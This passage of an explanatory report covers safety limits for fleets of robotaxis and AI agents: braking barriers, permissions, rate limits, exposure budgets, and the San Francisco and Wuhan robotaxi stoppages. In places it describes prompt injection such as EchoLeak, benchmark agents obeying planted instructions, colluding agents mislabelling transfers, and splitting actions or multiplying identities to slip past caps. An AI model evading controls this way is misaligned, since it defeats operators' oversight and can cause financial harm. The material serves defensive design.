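A Simplex monitor must therefore switch to the backup by the time the obstacle is 15 metres away. If it switches at 12 metres, the car has only 7 metres to brake and hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second.

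For the barrier, let D be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay and b the braking rate. The margin is whatever distance would be left over after a full stop:

h = D − vτ − v²/(2b)

When a command takes effect, the car is D − vτ from the obstacle, provided it has held its speed during the delay. From then on that distance shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the acceleration a, so h′ = −v − va/b. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives

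a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With α = 0.5 per second, the filter allows the following at 10 metres per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 35 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 25 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The car starts to slow gently at 35 metres instead of braking fully at 15. A larger α would let it approach faster and brake later.

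The guarantee holds only if the numbers it assumes are correct, and the operational design domain restricts the car to conditions where they are. On a slippery road where the brakes achieve 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 5 will let it come within 15 metres of an obstacle before braking, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Fog also lowers the safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. On a dry road, its top safe speed is about 18 metres per second when it can see 40 metres ahead and 10 when it can see 15. If the car misjudges the weather, it also misjudges how much room it has, and its safety filter will approve actions it should block.

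### When safe machines block one another

The braking rule protects a car from stationary obstacles. Suppose two cars using it meet head-on in a narrow street, both at 10 metres per second, and each treats the other as stationary. Both start to respond when they are 15 metres apart. They travel a combined 10 metres during the delay before braking, and collide at almost 9 metres per second each. They needed 30 metres to stop, and would have started responding at that distance if each had counted only half the gap as available for stopping.

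Rules that work for every pair of machines can also leave one machine with no permitted action. Suppose a car 25 metres from an obstacle must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, but another car is following so closely that it can avoid a collision only if the first car brakes at 2 or less. The first car could easily meet either requirement alone, but no acceleration satisfies both. Crowding makes such conflicts more likely because each machine must meet requirements for more neighbours at once.

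Traffic law resolves the conflict between the cars by making the follower responsible for its own distance, which in effect removes one of the two demands. Robots that can communicate have a stronger option. Each robot reserves a path on which it could stop, and it may adopt a new plan only if the stopping path for that plan crosses no other robot's reservation. If every new plan fails this test, the robot may still carry out the stop it has already reserved.

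A fleet in which every robot has stopped safely can remain stopped. A barrier condition only forbids dangerous movement, so a robot that stands still satisfies it. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each must give way to the car on its right, they will all wait forever. A fixed order of priority ends this deadlock, and so can random choice. Suppose each car moves forward with a probability of one in four in each round, and all stop again if more than one moves. Exactly one car then moves in 42% of rounds, so the first car gets through after about 2.4 rounds on average.

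Neither method helps once the cars have filled the space they need to move. If 20 cars are on a loop around a city block with room for exactly 20, and each may advance only into an empty space, none can move, whichever has priority. With 19 cars, one can move, which frees a space for the car behind it. To prevent the jam, the fleet needs a limit on the number of cars, such as the one set by the dispatcher's permits.

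Something like this happened during the San Francisco blackout. Landymore describes a video of at least five robotaxis stuck in one junction, and Smith noticed in the images that some robotaxis were blocking others. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Smith was judging from footage rather than Waymo's data, so the exact cause of each blockage is uncertain. Freeing cars in a particular order still makes sense, because staff who handle requests in the order they arrive may spend time on cars that can't move until another one does.

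### An operating domain for a software agent

AI agents that work through software tools should also act only in certain conditions. The headings used for vehicles describe those conditions fairly well.

| | Robotaxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets | Named folders, accounts and websites |
| Environment | Rain, fog, darkness | Untrusted input, missing data, failing services |
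| Others present | Traffic | People and agents that use the same files |
| Connectivity | Link to remote staff | A person available to approve actions |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, describes an agent's task in terms of goals, constraints, and budgets for things such as money, time and computing. It places a check at each stage of the agent's work. Filters examine inputs, a verifier compares the plan with the constraints, permission gates control the actions, and diagnostics look for unusual behaviour afterwards. Tamper-evident records cover every stage.

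It is harder to detect when a software agent has left its domain than when a car has. Water depth can be measured, but whether an agent's action is in scope can depend on what the action means. An agent told to tidy a folder is allowed to delete a duplicate but not the only copy of a contract, and the delete command is the same in both cases. Many software actions are also hard to undo. A car that has started towards a flood can still stop, but nobody can reliably recall a payment or an email once it has been sent, so the check has to come before the action.

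### Instructions and permissions

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do, for example by writing "do not open the payroll files" in the language model's instructions. The alternative is to give the agent a login that can't open those files, so that ordinary software outside the model blocks the request regardless of the model's reasoning.

An instruction is weaker because the model reads it as text, along with all its other input. Qi and colleagues explain that an attacker can hide commands in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them, because the model does not cleanly separate data from instructions. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw has been patched, but a similar attack could affect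 a fleet, because one email sent to every employee of a company could trigger every copy of the assistant that reads it.

Agents can also exceed their instructions even when no one is attacking them. Suppose an agent ignores a limit in one action out of 1,000, independently each time, and a task takes 200 actions. The agent will break the limit at least once in about 18% of tasks. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day should expect about 180 to include a breach.

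Qi and colleagues recommend least privilege, where an agent gets only the access its task requires. They also recommend credentials limited to particular services, and sandboxes where the agent can run programs without reaching anything else. The arrangement resembles Simplex, with the language model as the complex controller, the permission gate as the monitor, and refusing the action or asking a person as the usual backup.

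Permissions also have weaknesses. They don't account for intent, so an agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email. If they are too narrow, the agent keeps asking for approval, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Instructions are still useful for judgements within those permissions that no access rule can express, such as which of two similar files is the draft. But where a breach would be serious, the limits should not depend on the model following instructions.

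Permissions can also fail in combination, much as rules for pairs of vehicles do. Reading a customer database is harmless if the results stay inside the company, and sending email is harmless if the agent has seen nothing confidential, but an agent with both permissions can leak the database. Splitting the permissions between two agents does not help if the agents can exchange messages, because the first can read the data and pass it to the second, which can email it out while each stays within its own permissions. To prevent the leak, the operator has to track the data as it moves between agents and block it before it leaves the company.

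## How can the rate and total effect of a fleet's actions be capped?

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take, but they don't limit how many it takes or the total loss those actions could cause. An agent permitted to order spare parts can order them a thousand times. Operators therefore also need a rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a period, and a cap on total loss.

### The token bucket

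A common rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each action removes one token, and when the bucket is empty, the next action must wait or fail. At the start of any period of length t, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and at most rt more arrive before the period ends. The number of actions in the period therefore cannot exceed

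b + rt

With a burst limit b of 10 actions and a refill rate r of 2 per hour, an agent can take at most 10 actions at once and 16 in any three hours. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) sets the same kind of limit for internet traffic and requires it to hold over every period, regardless of when the period starts. A counter that resets at the start of each hour is weaker, because an agent limited to ten actions an hour could take ten at 9:59 and ten more at 10:00.

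The bucket can also account for the size of an action. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a common variation in which sending data uses one token per byte. A purchasing agent could likewise use one token per dollar spent, so it would gain nothing by splitting a large order into small ones.

### Why a cap on each agent does not cap the fleet

If n agents each have their own bucket, their combined limit is n(b + rt), which rises with each agent the operator adds even though the limit per agent stays the same. With the figures above, one agent can take 16 actions in three hours, 50 agents can take 800, and 1,000 agents can take 16,000.

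An operator can refuse to add an agent if the agents' combined limit would exceed what the shared resource can handle. Wroclawski calls this the most conservative approach, but also lets network equipment accept more traffic if its operator is confident that actual use will stay below the combined limit. That is reasonable when the agents are busy at different times, but a common trigger can make them all empty their buckets at once.

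Alternatively, all the agents can draw from one bucket, which limits the fleet's total to b + rt, regardless of how many agents it has. But a single faulty agent could then take every token, so each agent also needs its own smaller cap.

Even a shared bucket does not cap the total effect, because rt keeps growing with time. A fleet can lose money slowly for months without exceeding its rate limit.

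### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. An old routing function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router. Power Peg would then no longer stop when an order was filled, but Knight did not retest it.

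In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Other traders were affected too, as the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them.

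While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. They had also missed 97 automated emails, sent before the market opened, that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Knight's monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit.

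### What the market-access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. Under Rule 15c3-5, known as the market-access rule, brokers must have controls designed to block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that appear to be mistakes, because they duplicate others or exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

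The SEC found that Knight's controls met neither requirement. Even comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have revealed the problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight's own compliance review had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

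### An exposure budget for AI agents

A broker can set limits in a single unit, money. But AI agents may also delete data, change software or send confidential messages, and some of these actions are much harder to undo than others. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes an exposure budget for such agents, which caps the total loss that a fleet's actions could cause and counts each action against that total before it happens.

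In their example, a company has 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. An alert about rising prices then gives every agent a reason to buy at once. If each places one order of the maximum size, the fleet spends $2.5 million without any agent exceeding its own limit.

A shared budget lets a busy agent use what the others do not need. If the company instead divided its tolerance equally, each agent would get $5,000 of exposure. That would cap the fleet's total exposure but block many ordinary purchases, which are typically worth about $15,000.

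An action uses up budget according to its residual loss, the loss that remains after any cancellation, refund or other recovery. The simulated company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the charge allows for a bad outcome. It is set at 52% of the price because the company loses no more than that in 95% of cases. A $20,000 order therefore uses $10,400 of the budget, although the average loss on it is $5,000.

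Software outside the agent manages the budget in four steps:

1. **Price.** The software identifies the action from the tool and service that the agent is using, then sets the charge. An agent therefore can't describe a final payment as refundable to make it cheaper. If the software can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge that might fit.
2. **Reserve.** The software checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company. If all three have room, it sets the amount aside in each. Otherwise, it refuses the action or refers it to someone with authority to approve an exception.
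3. **Confirm.** Once the action has happened, the software moves the charge from reserved to spent. A repeated confirmation must not count twice.
4. **Cancel.** If the action does not go ahead, the software releases the reservation. A successful refund also restores some of the budget.

The software must check the budget and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents could both find the last $10,000 available and both spend it, just as several robotaxis could all enter the last free space on a block. Reservations also close a gap in Knight's controls, where some trading groups had position limits that did not count orders sent but not yet filled.

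### What the simulation found

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated the purchasing fleet 300 times. In each run, the agents proposed purchases at a low rate except during a burst, when each became 100 times as likely to propose one. On average, 50 agents make about 125 proposals during the burst and about 24 in the rest of the run. The table shows the average loss as a multiple of the $250,000 that the company tolerates.

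| Agents | Checks on each agent only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the separate checks approved every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. With 1,000 agents, the average loss was about $12 million. The shared budget kept the 50-agent fleet within its limit in every run.

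Losses under the shared budget stay near 0.48 of the $250,000 limit because each purchase uses up budget equal to 52% of its value, while the company loses an average of only 25%. The budget is full after about $481,000 of purchases, on which the company loses an average of $120,000. The remaining $130,000 is a safety margin, and keeping it means the company makes fewer purchases.

Counting each type of action against the budget at its own rate recovers some of that lost business. In a test that mixed refundable and final transactions, this budget allowed 1.8 times as much business as a cap that counted every transaction at its full value. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types were more alike.

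The researchers also tried a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Theirs stopped the fleet once observed losses reached $250,000. When it detected losses instantly, the fleet ended at 1.03 times the limit. When it detected them 50 time steps late, the fleet reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as having no breaker, because the burst lasted only 50 steps. A breaker that counts losses can prevent further harm but cannot reverse harm that is already final.

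These results clearly show why separate limits fail, but they are weaker evidence that an exposure budget would work in a real company. The researchers chose the distribution of losses and set the charges to match it, whereas a company would have to estimate both. They also did not test refunds or a budget shared between several computers. Their ledger took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge, but it ran in the memory of a single machine. A company's ledger would have to save every entry and stay consistent across several machines.

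### When the budget runs out

With a $250,000 budget, all the routine purchases before the burst went ahead, but only 14% of the purchases in the burst did. The burst used so much of the budget that later routine purchases had to wait for the next budget period. A price alert in the morning could therefore stop a company's agents from buying printer paper in the afternoon.

A bigger budget helps with this but weakens the protection. When the researchers doubled the budget to $500,000 and left the company's loss tolerance at $250,000, losses exceeded that tolerance in 33% of runs.

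Exceptions worked better. When an authority could approve up to 50 extra actions per period, 93% of the work after the burst went ahead, but exposure rose by $75,000. The software recorded that additional exposure separately so the company could see how much it had accepted. The cap on exceptions matters because an approver who could waive the budget without limit would effectively remove it.

### When the prices are wrong

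The budget limits the charges, so it limits actual losses only if the charges are high enough. If they are too high, the agents do less work, which the company will notice. At four times the correct charge, they completed only 5% of the business they proposed. Losses can build up unnoticed if the charges are too low. At half the correct charge, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, even though the budget showed no overrun.

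Misclassified actions are even more dangerous. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the fleet exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. The pricing step is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the people who write and audit each tool's description.

A trigger shared by many agents can also make a budget's previously accurate charges wrong. A rush to buy may leave every agent with goods that are hard to return or resell. In one test, such a rush cut the average recovery from 75% to 25% of the purchase price. A $20,000 purchase then lost an average of $15,000, but the budget still charged $10,400 for it. The fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs.

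Raising the charges during the burst solved this only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, the fleet still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting. The burst produces about 2.5 proposals per step, which together use roughly $20,000 of the budget, so ten steps at the old charges can use most of the $250,000.

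The charge can also miss rare but severe losses. It is a value at risk, the level that the loss does not exceed in 95% of cases, so it ignores the size of losses in the remaining 5%. An action with a 4% chance of losing $1 million therefore has a charge of zero. Two such actions, if independent, have a 7.8% chance of causing at least one loss, so the same method applied to the pair gives a charge of $1 million, even though their separate charges add up to zero.

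Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge this weakness in value at risk and point to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, as a measure without it. It would charge $800,000 for each of these actions. But a company would need good data on rare losses to calculate it, and a new kind of agent has little history.

### Do agents in the same situation take the same action?

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. To test this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of AI agents at work from the public benchmarks τ-bench and AgentDojo. They looked for actions with outside effects, such as paying, refunding, deleting or sending, which made up 22% of the agents' tool calls.

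Researchers compared repeated attempts at 165 tasks in τ-bench and found that the task largely determined which external actions the agents took. For some types of action, agreement between attempts was up to 198 standard deviations above what would be expected if the actions were unrelated to the task.

AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The researchers examined 35 such instructions, each of which at least 20 agents had encountered on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same type of outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

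This is more direct evidence than the finding that language models make the same mistakes on test questions, because it concerns actions. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence than the τ-bench result because the agents in AgentDojo acted alike even though they had different tasks. Agents given the same task in τ-bench should often take the same action, since a customer who is owed a refund should get one.

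Neither benchmark measures a live fleet, so the results do not show how often real agents encounter the same trigger, whether they act at the same moment or how much their losses rise together. The researchers conclude that this situation is the common case, but their evidence does not establish that.

### Mandatory delays

Under a mandatory delay, every transaction takes effect some time after the agent decides on it. Reid and colleagues recommend such delays for markets where many agents respond to the same signals. They also suggest clearance periods, during which the people responsible for the agents can intervene before a deal becomes final.

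A delay does not reduce the number of transactions. If 50 agents each place a buy order at 10:00 and every order waits an hour, all 50 take effect at 11:00 unless someone cancels them. A person who needs five minutes to review an order can check only 12 in that hour. Software could add up the waiting orders and cancel the excess, which would amount to enforcing a budget. The delay gives the software time to do this before any loss is final.

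Reid and colleagues also expect delays to damp feedback between agents, but that is not always true, as the grid batteries showed.

The two kinds of waiting burden different people. If an order is held before it reaches the seller, the buyer risks a price change. If the buyer can cancel after the seller has accepted, the seller must hold the goods and may lose another customer, so sellers are likely to raise their prices. Both kinds delay every ordinary transaction so that the operator can catch a few harmful ones.

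### Rising transaction charges

Reid and colleagues list pricing, along with quotas and rationing, as a way to control the use of a shared resource. A charge that rises with each transaction would especially discourage bursts. Suppose an agent's first transaction in an hour costs $1, its second $2, and so on. Ten transactions in that hour would cost $55, and 100 would cost $5,050.

A charge on transactions does not cap their total, because an agent will still act whenever it expects the benefit to exceed the charge. A common trigger can raise that benefit for every agent at once. If buying before a price rise saves $3,000, a $100 charge will stop very few purchases. To hold the fleet to a chosen total, whoever sets the charge must know how much each transaction is worth to the agents, and that value changes most during the events the cap is meant to handle.

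The owners of the busiest agents pay most of the cost, but a wealthy owner can keep going after poorer ones have stopped. A company that charges its own agents only moves money between its own accounts, so the charge has no effect unless the company instructs the agents to consider it.

### Splitting actions and identities

An agent can evade some caps by splitting one large action into many small ones, and an owner can evade others by running many agents that appear independent.

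| Cap | Splitting an action | Using many identities | Who bears the cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit on each action | Evades it | Not needed | Agents with one large, legitimate task |
| Token bucket for each agent | No gain if tokens reflect value | Adds a bucket for each identity | Agents with urgent bursts of work |
| Mandatory delay | Evades it if small actions are exempt | No gain if every action must wait | Everyone who trades |
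| Charge that rises for each agent | Costs more | Restarts the charge for each identity | Owners of busy agents |
| Shared exposure budget | No gain if charges reflect value | No gain if all identities share the budget | Anyone who needs to act after it is spent |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a $1.5 million transfer that an attacker split into orders below the $50,000 cap. The whole sum passed the checks on individual agents. The shared budget let through only $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer. When the researchers also limited each agent to 5% of the budget, the amount fell to $200,000.

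Spreading the spending over three budget periods worked better for the attacker than splitting did. The budget refilled each period, so 72% of the spending went through. A company can add a second budget that covers a longer period, but that budget has to be high enough to allow legitimate work and low enough to have an effect.

An operator with many agent identities can get around any cap that applies to each agent separately. With the rising charge above, 100 transactions by one agent cost $5,050, but one transaction by each of 100 agents costs $100 in total. Multiple identities may already be common. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person.

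To prevent this, the cap must apply to the owner, and every agent's identity must be traceable to an owner. A company can arrange that for its own agents because it issues their logins. In an open market, many agents have no verified owner, and each company's budget covers only its own fleet. Fifty companies that each stay within a $250,000 budget can still put a total of $12.5 million at risk if the same event triggers all their fleets.

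An attacker who can't evade a shared budget may try to exhaust it instead. A compromised agent could stop other agents from working by reserving large amounts for purchases it won't make. Making reservations expire limits how long the disruption lasts, and giving each workflow a separate budget reduces the effect on other workflows. In the simulation, one workflow completed 48% of its work when it shared a single budget with a rogue workflow, and 89% when the rogue workflow could use no more than 60% of the company's budget.

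## What should a machine do when it cannot go on, and what if many do it at once?

A fallback is what a machine does instead of its normal task when it reaches a limit or lacks something it needs, such as a sensor, a permission or a reply from a person. For example, a robotaxi that loses a camera could stop, carry on more slowly or ask a person for help.

A warehouse robot can usually stop safely where it is, but a car on a motorway must first reach a safe place, such as the hard shoulder or an exit, and needs enough working equipment to get there. A machine can stay useful by continuing with reduced function, but this is safe only if its remaining equipment can handle the easier task. For example, a car with a weakened laser scanner might drive at 20 mph and take no new passengers. Handing over to a person works if someone is available, understands the situation and can act in time. That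 person may be a driver in the car or a remote assistant, who responds to the car's requests for help but doesn't drive it.

In a fleet, every fallback uses something the machines share. Stopped cars occupy road or kerb space, slow cars reduce how many cars a road can carry, and handovers take staff time. A fallback that works for one machine can therefore fail when hundreds use it in the same hour.

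### When does a stop count as safe?

SAE J3016, the engineering standard for levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not finish its trip. A level 4 system must be able to reach this state without a person's help, whereas at level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them.

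The definition does not say how low the risk must be. A car that halts in the middle of a junction is stable and stopped, so its manufacturer could claim that it has reached the condition. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum requirement for a stop to count. He would classify a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If it just pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

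A minimum standard would be hard to write, because a car whose steering fails may have no better option than to stop in its lane. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, since people's cars break down in traffic too. But the comparison covers only one car at a time, and a two-minute pause that is tolerable from one car may not be from 20 on the same street. Smith treats that problem separately. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the automated cars themselves.

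### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars met the first dark signals at about noon and had little trouble with them for several hours. A car that asked remote staff to confirm that it could cross waited at the junction for an answer, which usually came soon.

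At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, and the backlog left some cars stopped at dark junctions. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). About nine minutes later Waymo suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or recall them to depots. It had already started returning cars at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told Lurie that her staff had cleared all the reported locations before 7 p.m.

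The city's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

The overload also delayed people trying to report the blockages. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that its crews had to move many of the cars. Waymo's filing reports only two cases of first responders moving cars, and SFCTA's summary reports at least two, so the true number is unclear.

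The figure most often quoted from that day, 1,593, is the number of stoppages rather than cars. California defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area, so they averaged about two stoppages each. But SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

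The count of stoppages is a rough measure of the disruption. It may overstate the effect of dark signals, because Waymo says it can include stops caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers. It also counts a three-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. The rest needed manual retrieval, which fits the city's figure of 63.

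In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since grown too large for them. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the company had not suspended service sooner partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and partly because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

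Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there need to ask less often. SFCTA adds that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and began to prioritise urgent problems. State regulators asked about its procedures for major disruptions before approving an expansion in August 2026, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

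Some of these changes apply only to blackouts, but a fleet can get stuck for other reasons. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars. Some ran out of power and needed towing.

### How 70 staff can leave 380 cars waiting

A simple model shows how a small change in the cars' behaviour can overwhelm the staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for two minutes between dark junctions, and 70 remote staff take 90 seconds to handle a request. These numbers are invented, although The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. The staff can handle at most

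70 / 1.5 ≈ 46.7 requests a minute

If all the cars are moving, they reach 500 junctions a minute. When 5% of these arrivals prompt a request, the staff receive about 25 requests a minute and cope easily. About 36 cars are stopped at any moment, each for the 90 seconds its request takes.

When 15% prompt a request, the staff initially receive 75 a minute, and the backlog grows. It does not grow forever, because a waiting car reaches no new junctions. If M cars are still moving, they make 0.5 × 0.15 × M requests a minute, and the backlog stops growing when that equals the staff's capacity:

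0.075M = 46.7, so M ≈ 622

The other 378 cars are stopped. Staff are dealing with 70 of them, and 308 are waiting. A car that joins the queue waits about 6.6 minutes (308 / 46.7) before anyone looks at its request.

| Encounters that prompt a request | Cars stopped | Wait before staff respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | None |
| 10% | 70 | Almost none |
| 12% | 222 | 3.3 minutes |
| 15% | 378 | 6.6 minutes |
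| 30% | 689 | 13 minutes |

Up to about 10%, the staff keep up, apart from short waits when requests bunch together. Just above that, the number of stopped cars rises steeply. An operator that has only seen small outages could therefore conclude that its system has plenty of spare capacity, when a slightly longer or larger outage would overwhelm it.

The backlog also grows quickly. If the share jumps from 5% to 15%, about 220 cars are stopped after ten minutes and 300 after twenty. In San Francisco, service was suspended nearly an hour after requests surged.

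If the share falls back to 5%, the queue clears in about 11 minutes, but it can persist if late answers are useless. Suppose the wait is so long that the traffic has changed by the time staff answer, and 60% of cars have to ask again. The staff then release only about 19 cars a minute. Even with the share back at 5%, about 250 cars remain stopped, and the wait stays long enough that answers keep arriving out of date. This would be a metastable failure, as when an overloaded web service sends replies that its users have stopped waiting for.

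Smith suspected something similar in San Francisco, though he called it speculation. He has seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests, and he warned that these could cause spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause.

### Testing the remedies

**The operator could add staff.** At 15%, the fleet would keep about 101 people busy, so a team of 110 could manage. On a 5% day, only 36 of them would be busy. The operator could instead keep trained people on call. If 40 more started work 20 minutes into the surge, they would clear the queue in about 15 minutes. In a Reuters article carried by Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A worse event would need a bigger reserve, since about 184 people would be busy at 30%.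 Staff also can't help a car whose own safety checks reject everything they suggest, a possibility Smith raises.

**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. If each answer releases one car, triage does not reduce the number of stopped cars, because the staff still handle 46.7 requests a minute. But suppose one request in ten comes from a car blocking an emergency route. In a team of 70, someone finishes a request every 1.3 seconds on average, so staff can respond to those cars within seconds. The other cars wait about 7.3 minutes instead of 6.6.

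Triage can also shorten the queue if staff first free the cars that are blocking others. Finding out which cars are urgent is difficult, and in San Francisco some of the people who knew were waiting on hold.

Cutting the share of requests from 15% to 10% reduces the number of stopped cars from 378 to 70 without hiring anyone. Waymo's blackout marking reduces requests, but it needs to take effect within minutes to prevent most of the backlog.

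But nobody checks the decisions that the cars no longer ask about. With all 1,000 cars moving, a cut from 15% to 5% removes 50 checks a minute. If staff would have corrected one in 100 of those decisions, the cars would make 30 uncorrected mistakes an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how much harm the stopped cars would have done.

Suppose a car that has waited a minute for a response crosses by default when the junction looks clear. The number of stopped cars then falls from 378 to about 135. However, about 18 cars a minute cross without confirmation, even though they had requested it because their confidence was low.

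A more cautious default is to leave the junction by the easiest route and park. About 260 cars would park and about 120 would still be stopped at junctions. As many cars would be idle as before, but two-thirds of them would be out of the traffic. At 6.5 metres each, the parked cars would need about 1.7 kilometres of free kerb, so the operator would have to know before the blackout where that space was.

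It makes sense for the operator to combine these remedies by reducing requests as soon as it detects the blackout, using triage for those that remain, and having every car park if it gets no answer. Parking by default matters most because the other remedies depend on a working connection between the cars and the company. Smith pointed out that if the blackout had also cut off wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help.

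### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The next big stoppage came on the evening of 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A lost connection may have caused the stoppage, although nobody has established that publicly.

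A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Carscoops puts it at about 200. The doors opened, but The Republic reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

Passengers who tried to reach a person had very different experiences. One pressed the emergency button after ten minutes and reached customer service within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated road and called repeatedly, but nobody answered, and his trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

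Police initially attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, which could mean almost anything. There are at least two more specific explanations:

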